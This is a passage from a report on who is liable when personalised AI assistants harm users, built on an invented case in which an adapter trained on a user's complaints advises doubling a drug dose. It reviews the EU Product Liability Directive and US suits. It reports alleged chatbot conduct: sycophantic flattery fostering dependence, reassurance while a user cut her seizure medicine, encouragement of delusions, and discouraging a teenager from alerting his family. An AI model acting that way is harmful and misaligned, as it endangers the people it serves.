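The calculation is easier for an adapter than for a whole model, but with 3.4 million weights, H still has more than 11 trillion entries, so programs have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached its lowest error and that removing one example changes little. A personal adapter trained with two or three passes through the data each night may not meet the first condition, and there seems to be no established error rate for this use. An investigator can reasonably use the estimates to choose which chats to leave out of a retraining experiment, but should not treat them as findings.

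LINEUP has eight numbers per user, so H would have 64 entries, few enough for a program to compute exactly. But the estimate would miss how the history affects the choice of shared components.

### Auditing the whole supply chain

In practice, one company may supply the shared model, another train the adapters, and a third run the memory. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that audits should cover how such parts interact. An auditor who tests only the model will miss effects that arise from combining the parts, and one who tests only the finished product may find a failure but be unable to tell what caused it.

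One example is a workplace support chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. This turns a passing remark into a formal report, even if no component malfunctioned.

The invented figures for the medicine case support their argument. The adapter company would find a rate of 6% when testing without memory, and the memory company would find 8% when testing without the adapter. Each could honestly report a modest increase, but neither would have seen the 42% rate that users got.

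An engineer can remove an adapter stored in its own file, or a memory stored as text, and put it back to see whether the output changes. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison of AI supply chains to a blended soup, in which nobody can reliably pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong. That seems too pessimistic for parts that can be removed this way. It fits better when someone has merged the adapters into the model and deleted the originals, or when the companies won't let anyone run their parts together. The paper proposes research directions but tests no method, so the problem of access remains. A company that builds a product from suppliers' parts could require in its contracts that they keep old versions and make them available for joint tests after an injury.

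### What standard of proof this could meet

A signed reply whose hash the provider published before the dispute could meet even a strict standard of proof for what the assistant wrote. It would be weaker evidence of which adapter ran, unless trusted hardware had checked the adapter file. A court shouldn't conclude from a match in writing style alone that a particular adapter produced a text.

Many civil courts ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm. Experiments that switch components on and off can meet that standard. In the invented example, the full variant gives 42 harmful replies in 100 runs. At most 8 of those would have happened without the adapter, so at least 34 of the 42, or 81%, needed it. With 1,000 runs per combination, the 95% range for that figure is about 76% to 85%. By the same reasoning, at least 86% of the harmful replies needed the memory. The two percentages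 can add up to more than 100% because a reply may need both components.

These percentages depend on a correctly rebuilt variant and a sound definition of a harmful reply. They also fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The provider usually controls the snapshots, software and logs, so an expert for the injured user should be able to repeat the experiment on the same files. As with a replay, both sides should agree on the experiment's design in advance, including which combinations to run.

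Evidence about training data will usually be weaker. Repeated retraining might show that six months of complaints about doctors made the advice more likely, but it will rarely show that one message did. None of these experiments can show that the user took the double dose because of the reply, although the law sometimes lets a court presume a causal link.

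## Who is liable under European Union law

The injured user in the medicine case would most likely sue the provider. The main European Union law for such a claim is the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It replaces rules from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. Under the directive, manufacturers are liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not negligent. The user normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

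### National laws and the start date

The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules continue for those placed on the market before that date. (Read literally, this leaves out a product released on 9 December itself. Germany's bill avoids the gap by keeping the old law only for products released up to 8 December.)

A directive works through national laws, which member states had to put in place by the same date. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October, but some states are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria was consulting on a draft until 12 November and had no government bill in parliament by 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, though courts must interpret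 existing national law in line with it as far as possible. States may not make their rules stricter or looser unless the directive allows it, so the German law is a fair guide to the others.

### Which harms count

The directive covers death and personal injury, which includes an overdose. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses the property only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data for work. National law may not cap compensation, and the old €500 deduction for property damage no longer applies.

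Under the directive, personal injury includes medically recognized damage to psychological health. The recitals in the preamble, which guide interpretation but are not binding, describe this as certified damage that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. If an assistant's constant agreement contributed to a psychotic episode, the user could have a claim, although it might be hard to prove that the assistant was a cause. Someone who became too dependent on the assistant but had no recognized illness probably could not use the directive. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability under it either.

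### Software or information

Software is a product even if people use it over the internet or for free, and the recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. But the recitals do not count information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product, so the provider's first defence might be that no product caused the injury.

In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice decided a similar question under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The provider could likewise argue that "double the dose" is bad advice that does not make its product defective.

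The user probably has the better argument. The newspaper only printed words that a person had written, while the assistant generated its advice by running a program, and according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". If the directive never applied to a chatbot's replies, it would do little about chatbots, even though it expressly covers AI systems. No court has yet decided this question under the new rules.

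### Was the variant defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large is entitled to expect, not by any particular person's expectations. So the provider couldn't excuse the advice by showing that this user wanted an assistant that agreed with them about doctors, and the user couldn't demand a higher standard because they trusted the assistant as much as they would a family doctor.

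Courts also consider reasonably foreseeable use. The provider had told the model to refer dose questions to a doctor or pharmacist, which suggests that the provider expected people to ask such questions. A notice such as "this assistant can make mistakes" would not make an otherwise defective product safe.

It is harder to say which product the court should judge. The company's strongest argument is that the product is the whole assistant, which millions of people use. Every language model sometimes gives a bad answer, and the public knows this. If dangerous answers are very rare across all users, the assistant may be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The user would need to show more than that the unadapted shared model gave a safer answer, since a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

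The strongest reading for the claimant is that the product is the variant this person was using. In the switching experiment's invented results, that variant gave harmful advice in 42% of reruns, compared with 1% for the shared model without memory. On this reading, the variant could be defective however safe the shared model is, just as one exploding bottle in ten million is defective however good the others are.

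Article 7(2)(c) also supports the claimant, because it requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to continue learning. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

With a rate of 42%, the claimant's reading seems much more convincing. The company would have a stronger case if replays showed that the variant gave dangerous advice once in 1,000 runs, about as often as the shared model. The dispute would then be about whether the public may expect any chatbot to be safer than that, and personalization would matter little.

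Evidence that other people's variants failed might help the user only slightly in proving a defect. Recital 30 would let a court find a product defective without examining it if another item from the same production series was defective. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a bill with an explanatory memorandum, links this rule to products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices. A general assistant is not such a product, and adapters from the same procedure are meant to differ. The rule fits better if a fault in the procedure affects every adapter, for example if one night's training removes the referral for everybody.

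### How little there is on learning products

The directive is meant to cover AI but contains very little on products that keep learning. Article 7(2)(c), on learning, is one of nine listed circumstances. It does not specify how much weight learning should get, or whether a court should compare an adapted product with its original version, the previous night's version or other people's versions. It also leaves open what happens when the training data came from the user's own behaviour.

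The strong statement about unexpected behaviour appears only in a recital. The German memorandum puts it more weakly, as a factor in judging whether the product is defective. A company could cite that wording to argue that learning dangerous behaviour does not automatically make its product defective.

The rule gives providers almost no guidance on how much testing is enough, though there is a reasonable case for keeping it general, since detailed provisions about adapters could soon be out of date. Danda's *Neue Europäische Produkthaftung* describes European liability law as adapting to digitalization, and for learning products that adaptation is unfinished.

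### Control after release

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. This defence makes sense for a kettle that someone later damaged, but it could also protect a company that retrains its product every night from liability for defects introduced by the retraining.

The directive therefore removes the defence where the defect comes from software, updates, missing safety updates or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorizes changes, or is merely able to supply updates. Recital 50 mentions machine-learning algorithms. In the medicine case, the provider trained the adapter and put it into service, so it could not escape liability by proving that the assistant was safe when the user signed up six months earlier. This is probably the part of the directive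 that applies most clearly to personal variants.

According to the Bundesregierung memorandum, if the manufacturer still controls the product when an injury happens, a court judges the product's safety by the standards that apply on the date of the injury. A provider that never updated its tests could therefore fail a standard that did not exist when it launched the assistant.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered, given the most advanced accessible scientific and technical knowledge. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. If the manufacturer still controls the product, the defence depends on the state of scientific and technical knowledge throughout that time, so the manufacturer has to keep following the research and correct defects as they become discoverable.

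The test is whether anyone could discover the defect, and putting questions to the finished adapter would have revealed it. At a failure rate of 42%, ten questions like the user's, asked with the same memory, would almost certainly have been enough. The provider could argue that nobody can predict from six months of complaints what an adapter will later recommend, which is largely true but does not show that the defect was undiscoverable. A much rarer fault is expensive to look for in every adapter, but the expense does not make it undiscoverable either.

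Member states may keep existing laws that deny companies this defence. They may also deny it for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies doing so. Germany's bill generally keeps the defence but denies it for certain genetically modified products, though not for AI.

### Getting evidence from the provider

An outsider could hardly prove any of this without the provider's files. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. In the medicine case, a saved conversation and hospital records might be enough. The user could then ask for the adapter, the memory, the logs and the results of the nightly checks.

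The disclosure order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Requests for other users' adapters would be harder to justify, because those adapters could reveal private information. The provider may have to compile new documents from existing evidence and present them in an understandable form. It is less certain that the provider must also rebuild the variant and rerun the question hundreds of times. An order giving the user's expert access to the files would avoid this uncertainty.

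Either side can request disclosure from the other. The provider can ask for the rest of the conversation or for an adapter stored on the user's phone if it shows that it needs it for its defence.

The German chamber of commerce (DIHK) objected to parts of this system and, in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), called for the disclosure rules to preserve procedural fairness. The government estimated that companies would receive about 1,000 disclosure requests a year and spend 40 minutes on each, at a total cost of about €26,000. Forty minutes may be realistic for an ordinary product file, but finding and preserving every part of a personal variant would take far longer.

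### When a court presumes a defect or a cause

The user still has the burden of proof, but several presumptions make it lighter. The provider can rebut all of them.

| What leads to the presumption | What the court presumes | How it might apply in the medicine case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect | It applies if the provider has the adapter and refuses to hand it over |
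| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | It would cover a missing logging function that the law required, but the assistant probably has no such duty |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | A defect | This is arguable, because doubling the dose is correct for some patients |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | This is strong, because an overdose is a typical result of dangerous dose advice |
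| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | This is also strong, because the recitals give machine learning as an example of complexity |

The first presumption may not apply if the nightly job overwrote the adapter before anyone complained. The adapter may then no longer be "at the defendant's disposal", so the provider might not breach a disclosure order by failing to produce it. A company could then benefit from keeping poor records, which would be a bad result. The last presumption may partly correct this, since losing the adapter makes proof much harder, and national rules on destroyed evidence may also help. But the user would still have to show that a defect was likely.

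The user may not have to prove whether the adapter or the memory caused the harm. If the provider supplied both, a defect in their combination is enough. If separate companies supplied them, the company that combined them is liable for the finished product, and the supplier of a defective component can be liable too. When several companies are liable, the user can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can try to recover a share from the others.

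Given the invented results, each supplier could argue that its part did little harm when tested alone and that the other company's design had created the 42% rate. The European Union directive gives component makers a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. That could leave the combining company liable for all the damages, which is fairly sensible because it was best placed to test the parts together.

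### A new product every night?

An adapter is software, so it can be a product or a component of one. Most nightly adapters would probably count as ordinary updates that don't make the whole assistant a new product, but one that greatly changed the risk might be a substantial modification.

Existing product safety rules decide first whether a change is substantial. If they set no threshold, the directive requires two things:

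- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer did not foresee it in the initial risk assessment.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

A nightly update that makes the assistant's replies shorter would fail this test, but one that makes it recommend changes to prescribed doses might pass. As with the AI Act's rules on approving changes, it is unclear whether the provider must foresee the result of the retraining or only the retraining itself. If the provider did foresee the dangerous result, the change may not be substantial, but the provider's risk assessment would be good evidence that it knew of the danger.

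In the medicine case, the provider remains liable for defects caused by either an update or a substantial modification, if the change was within its control. But the distinction between them affects time limits, because a substantially modified product legally counts as new from the day of the change.

If the provider launched the assistant in November 2026 and an adapter injured someone in June 2027, the provider could argue that the old law applies. The user could reply that a dangerous change in 2027 had created a new product under the new law, but this argument would fail if the change was only an ordinary update.

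The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, though it can last 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Claimants must also sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and whom to sue. An ordinary update doesn't restart the ten years, so in principle a one-day-old adapter could injure someone after the period for the assistant had expired. Few providers are likely to keep the same shared model for that long, however.

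### Users who train or own their adapters

It is much more natural to call the provider, rather than the user, the manufacturer of the defective product, because the provider chose the data and the training settings, ran the training and put the result into service. The European Union definition of a manufacturer does include someone who develops a product for their own use, so a provider might argue that the user made the product by supplying six months of training data. But the user supplied that data only by talking to an assistant.

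Even someone who deliberately trains an adapter at home would rarely be liable to others under the directive. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer only if they supply it or put it into service in the course of a commercial activity. The EU's general product safety rules also do not count changes that consumers make for their own use as substantial modifications. However, a therapist who retrains an assistant and offers it to clients could well be liable as a manufacturer.

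Liability under the directive depends on control, so owning the weights does not settle who is liable. The table shows who would most likely be liable in several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who is probably liable for a defective adapter |
| --- | --- |
| The user owns the file, but the provider retrains it every night | The provider |
| The provider's app trains the adapter on the user's phone | The provider, because its program makes the changes and it can update that program |
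| The user takes the file away and retrains it privately with other software | Nobody for the user's own changes, though the provider remains liable for defects in what it supplied |
| The user installs a hobbyist's free adapter | Possibly nobody |
| The user installs an adapter that a company sells | The company that made it, and also the provider if it presented the adapter as part of its assistant |

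The directive does not cover the hobbyist, because they did not supply the adapter as part of a commercial activity. Uploading free, open-source software to a public site is not by itself a commercial activity. Supplying it in exchange for personal data could be, unless the data served only to improve security or compatibility. If a company builds the hobbyist's adapter into its own product, the company is liable for the adapter's defects.

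A provider does not consent to an outside adapter merely by making it technically possible to load one. The user could still claim that the shared model itself was defective. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with the model, and providers know that people exchange adapters. The claim might succeed if the shared model loses all its safeguards when a user loads a popular adapter for writing poetry. It would be weaker if the user had installed an adapter advertised as removing safety rules.

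Under these rules, a provider that keeps control of adapters can test them and undo mistakes, but it remains liable for what they learn. This gives it an incentive to hand the files to users and end all updates, which could reduce its liability but leave users with less protection.

### The user's own fault

Compensation can be lower, or zero, if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. The provider in the medicine case would point out that the user doubled a prescribed dose without asking a pharmacist and may have ignored the leaflet. If a clear warning accompanied the advice, this argument could substantially reduce the award.

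The user's complaints about doctors are a weaker basis for blame. Complaining to an assistant is normal use, and the user may not have known that the provider was training on the complaints. It would also be odd for the provider to treat users' opinions as negligence when it built the system to adapt to them. The provider would have a better argument if the user had refused a safety update or kept using an adapter after a specific warning. The recitals give failure to install an update as an example of negligence.

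Under the directive, the provider can't use its contract to exclude liability to the injured person. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the provider's liability to the user either, so the provider could still owe full compensation if a friend encouraged the overdose.

### What remains under national law

Other claims depend on national law, which often requires proof of fault. In Germany, an injured person can also sue for negligence under the Civil Code, but has to show that the company breached a duty of care. The company could defeat that claim with good records of nightly checks and monthly samples, but not a claim under the directive, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defect even if it tested carefully.

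The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

Some members of the European Parliament want to bring back the withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that Socialists and Greens called for new AI liability rules in an October 2026 debate, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. Regulators can fine companies that break the AI Act, but those fines do not compensate the people the companies injured. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the gaps left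 by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI system.

Suppose a personal adapter learns that a user is enthusiastic about a risky investment and encourages them to put in their savings, which they then lose. The Product Liability Directive does not cover the loss, and Germany's main negligence rule generally protects people's bodies and property rather than their wealth as such. The user would probably have to rely on the contract with the provider. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove but would not have created a new right to compensation for lost savings.

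## Who is liable under United States law

State law governs most injury claims in the United States, and judges have developed much of it case by case. The rules for chatbots are emerging from lawsuits, nearly all of them unfinished. One of these lawsuits is a close real-life parallel to the medicine case.

Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy, sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), the chatbot helped her cut her anti-seizure medicine from 400 milligrams towards zero and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors said this was unsafe. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy in early 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in California on 27 October, alleging that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI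 Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

The chatbots in this suit and the others below adapted to users through conversation and, in some cases, memory. None of the suits is known to involve weights trained on one user, so no ruling in them directly settles who is liable for a personal adapter.

### Routes to a claim

| Claim | What the user has to prove | How it might apply in the medicine case |
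| --- | --- | --- |
| Design defect | The product was less safe than consumers expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | The provider trained adapters on complaints about doctors and let them answer dose questions |
| Failure to warn | The provider knew or could have known of a danger and did not warn about it adequately | It never told users that months of complaints could change the medical advice they got |
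| Negligence | The provider took less care than a reasonable company would, and this caused the injury | It tested the shared model but not the variants |
| Consumer protection | The provider misled customers or treated them unfairly | It advertised the assistant as tested for safety when it had tested only the shared model |

The first two claims usually fall under strict liability, so the user does not have to prove carelessness. Consumer-protection law is less useful to an injured person. Under California's unfair competition law, for example, a private claimant can get money back and a court order, but not damages for an overdose.

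A fifth route, manufacturing defect, might suit personal variants better than the other four. Under it, a maker is liable for an item that departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a flaw in the glass, however careful the maker was. The provider intended its assistant to refer dose questions to a pharmacist, and this variant did not. But the provider could reply that its design was the adaptation procedure, which worked as intended and produced the correct adapter for the data. No court seems to have considered this argument.

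### Products, speech and Section 230

The main ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app, and she alleged that the app's design was responsible. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

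That distinction could decide the medicine case. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The provider would argue that "double the dose" is likewise only an idea. The user should therefore base the claim on the nightly training and the missing safeguards rather than on that sentence. The court also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to work as designed.

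OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Social media companies have also argued that their platforms are services. Some courts have dismissed claims on that ground, while others have looked at each feature separately. Under the second approach, a court could treat nightly retraining as a product even if the assistant as a whole is a service.

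Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The free-speech organization FIRE objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis was cursory and that courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades. That objection has some force, since people use chatbots to get ideas and information. But even if the output is speech, a company might still be liable for dangerous medical advice.

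Judge Conway refused to allow an early appeal. The parties then settled on confidential terms, according to the anonymous website swspeech.pages.dev. No higher court therefore reviewed the order, and it does not bind other judges. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned soon after the ruling that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope.

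Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act offers a separate defence, which protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It covers a forum that hosts a user's bad medical advice, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so the defence looks weak here. A provider of personal adapters could argue that the adapter only reflects what the user wrote. This argument is not very convincing either, because the user complained about doctors but never wrote "double the dose".

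Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to chatbots. Social media cases offer some guidance, although those companies mostly carry other people's posts. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge sent claims about the apps' effects on young people's mental health to trial despite the companies' Section 230 defence. In March 2026, juries in California and New Mexico found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

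### Memory as a design defect

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the clearest case in which plaintiffs allege that a chatbot's memory is part of a defective design. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents' amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from alerting his family.

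The complaint alleges that OpenAI turned memory on by default and that GPT-4o used it to build a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" that kept Adam engaged. It also alleges that the system did not act on stored information that could have protected him. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. These allegations are compatible, because a company could use personal data to make replies more appealing and still fail to use it to recognize danger.

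The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's testing was inadequate. It alleges, citing a later OpenAI document, that GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm category when testers asked single questions but 73.5% in longer conversations. If a court accepts that this gap made the testing unreasonable, a provider of personal variants could hardly defend itself with stateless tests alone.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Its other defences include misuse, the user's own fault and Section 230, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*. OpenAI also said in *Our approach to mental health-related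 litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

*Raine* seems to have had no verdict by early December 2026. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve ChatGPT cases in February, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reported on 1 December that families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

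Other suits also depend on how a chatbot treated one person over time. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A separate state case concerns his killing of his mother. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause the estate's case while the state case continued. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

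### The suits by state governments

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated but separate suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI made misleading claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, and that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent. They are seeking penalties, damages and court orders to change the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

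OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The suits are at an early stage. EconoTimes reported that Oregon filed another in November, seeking $2 billion (*Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit*, 2026).

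A suit about misleading safety claims avoids much of the difficulty with personal variants. To prove that a provider misled the public about its testing, a state could compare the advertising with the test records. It would not have to rebuild anyone's adapter or establish what caused a particular injury. But penalties generally go to the state, so the user in the medicine case might get nothing.

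### A safer design for the medicine case

Many states require the user to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In California, once the user shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

An alternative design seems possible even when nobody can point to the weights that produced the advice, because the alternative can be a change to the surrounding system. The provider could have sent medical questions to the shared model without the adapter or the memory, or checked each medical reply against the shared model's before sending it. National Law Review therefore seems too pessimistic for this case when it suggests that standard arguments about alternative designs may not fit because developers know so little about why a model makes particular choices. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's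 chief executive, on that lack of knowledge.

The second option is cheap. Generating the extra replies would cost about $24,000 a year by the earlier estimate. If judging them cost ten times as much, the total would be $264,000. A common way to think about negligence, which Judge Learned Hand put as a formula in 1947, is that a company should take a precaution when

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

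Over a year, the right-hand side is the total loss the company could expect to prevent. One prevented injury worth $1 million would justify the comparison. The provider's best argument is that its classifier might have missed this user's remark, because a safer design helps the user's case only if it would probably have prevented this injury.

The choice of alternative design also affects the proof of causation. In the invented switching experiment, removing only the adapter would have prevented at least 81% of the harmful replies, and removing the memory as well would have prevented at least 97.6%. The user's lawyer would therefore do better to propose a design that leaves out both.

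### The user's data as misuse or fault

In *Raine*, OpenAI pointed out that its terms prohibit asking about self-harm and require parental consent for users under 18. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called it amazing that the company would blame Adam for breaking its terms, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

A misuse defence would be much weaker in the medicine case. A manufacturer generally remains responsible for uses it could foresee, and complaining to an assistant counts as normal use, as it does under European law. The defence would be stronger if the user had deliberately given the assistant false medical records to get round the referral.

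Doubling the dose without asking a pharmacist is better evidence of the user's fault. In California, if a jury valued the injury at $1 million and put 30% of the fault on the user, the award would be $700,000. Many states award nothing once the user's share reaches about half, and a few award nothing for negligence if the user was at fault at all.

Personalization may also make it harder for a company to claim it did not know about a user's situation or plans. In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the user planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A provider that stores a line about avoiding clinics and trains on six months of complaints has more information about its user. But software processing a message does not prove that anyone at the company knew its contents, and courts may well disagree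 about how much that matters.

### Getting the logs and the adapter

Lawsuits in the United States include discovery, in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. For the medicine case, the user's lawyer should ask for:

- the adapter that gave the advice, its logged hash and the earlier snapshots
- the memory, instructions and filters as they were at that moment
- the conversations and settings that the provider used for training
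- the results of safety checks, and any internal messages about skipping or weakening them
- supervised access to the shared model and the old software, so that an expert can rerun the question.

The provider will probably object that the shared model is a trade secret. A court could let the expert run the tests on the provider's computers and forbid the expert to disclose what they learn.

Families have already had trouble getting ordinary chat logs. Garcia told a US Senate committee in 2025 that Character Technologies had withheld her son's last messages as trade secrets. In the case over Soelberg's killing of his mother, her estate complained that OpenAI had declined to provide his full chat history. In *Raine*, the family had many of the chats, and the dispute was about whether they would be public. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part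 of them secret.

A court can also order a company to hand over another person's chats. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until the 17th to provide an alleged stalker's chat logs to the lawyers of the woman suing the company. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it.

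A company generally has to preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but a nightly job can overwrite a user's adapter before anyone complains. A federal judge can let a jury assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them, but can order milder remedies if it lost them carelessly. The user's lawyer should therefore write to the provider immediately and ask it to preserve the adapters and snapshots as well as the chats, because the provider might leave the nightly job running if the letter mentions only "chat history".

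Preserving evidence can affect people outside the dispute. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. An order limited to one injured user's variant of a model would intrude far less.

### State statutes and federal law

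California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The provider in the medicine case therefore could not escape liability by saying that the adapter learned the bad advice by itself. The provider could still argue that it did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the injury, or that the user was partly at fault.

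Another California law, Senate Bill 243, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law might cover an assistant that had become a user's confidant, but it has no rule about medicine doses.

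Congress does not appear to have passed a law that overrides these state claims. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. States were still filing new suits in November 2026.

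The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. That would largely end the argument over whether they are products or services, though users would still have to prove that a defect caused their harm. The bill does not appear to have become law.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

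Some scholars want developers to pay for harm from advanced AI even when nobody can prove a defect. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 for this kind of strict liability and for compulsory insurance, mainly to reduce the risk of catastrophes. Under such a rule, a user harmed by a personal variant would not have to prove which test the provider should have run. The provider knows its procedure best, and having to pay for every injury would give it a reason to look for cheaper ways to prevent injuries.

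Suppose the assistant injures 100 of its 10 million users a year, at an average cost of $1 million. Strict liability would cost the provider $100 million a year, or $10 per user. Nightly testing costs about $88 million by the earlier estimate, so it would save the provider money only if it prevented more than 88 of the 100 injuries. The comparison with the shared model would recover its cost by preventing a single injury. Strict liability would encourage the provider to take effective precautions, but not necessarily the most thorough ones.

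One objection to strict liability is that a provider would pay for bad advice but earn little extra from good advice, so it might stop answering medical questions altogether. That would most hurt people who have trouble seeing a doctor. Courts would also still have to decide whether the chatbot caused the harm, which is the hardest question in many of these suits. A person who was already ill, or who would have changed the dose anyway, might have had the same bad outcome without the conversation.

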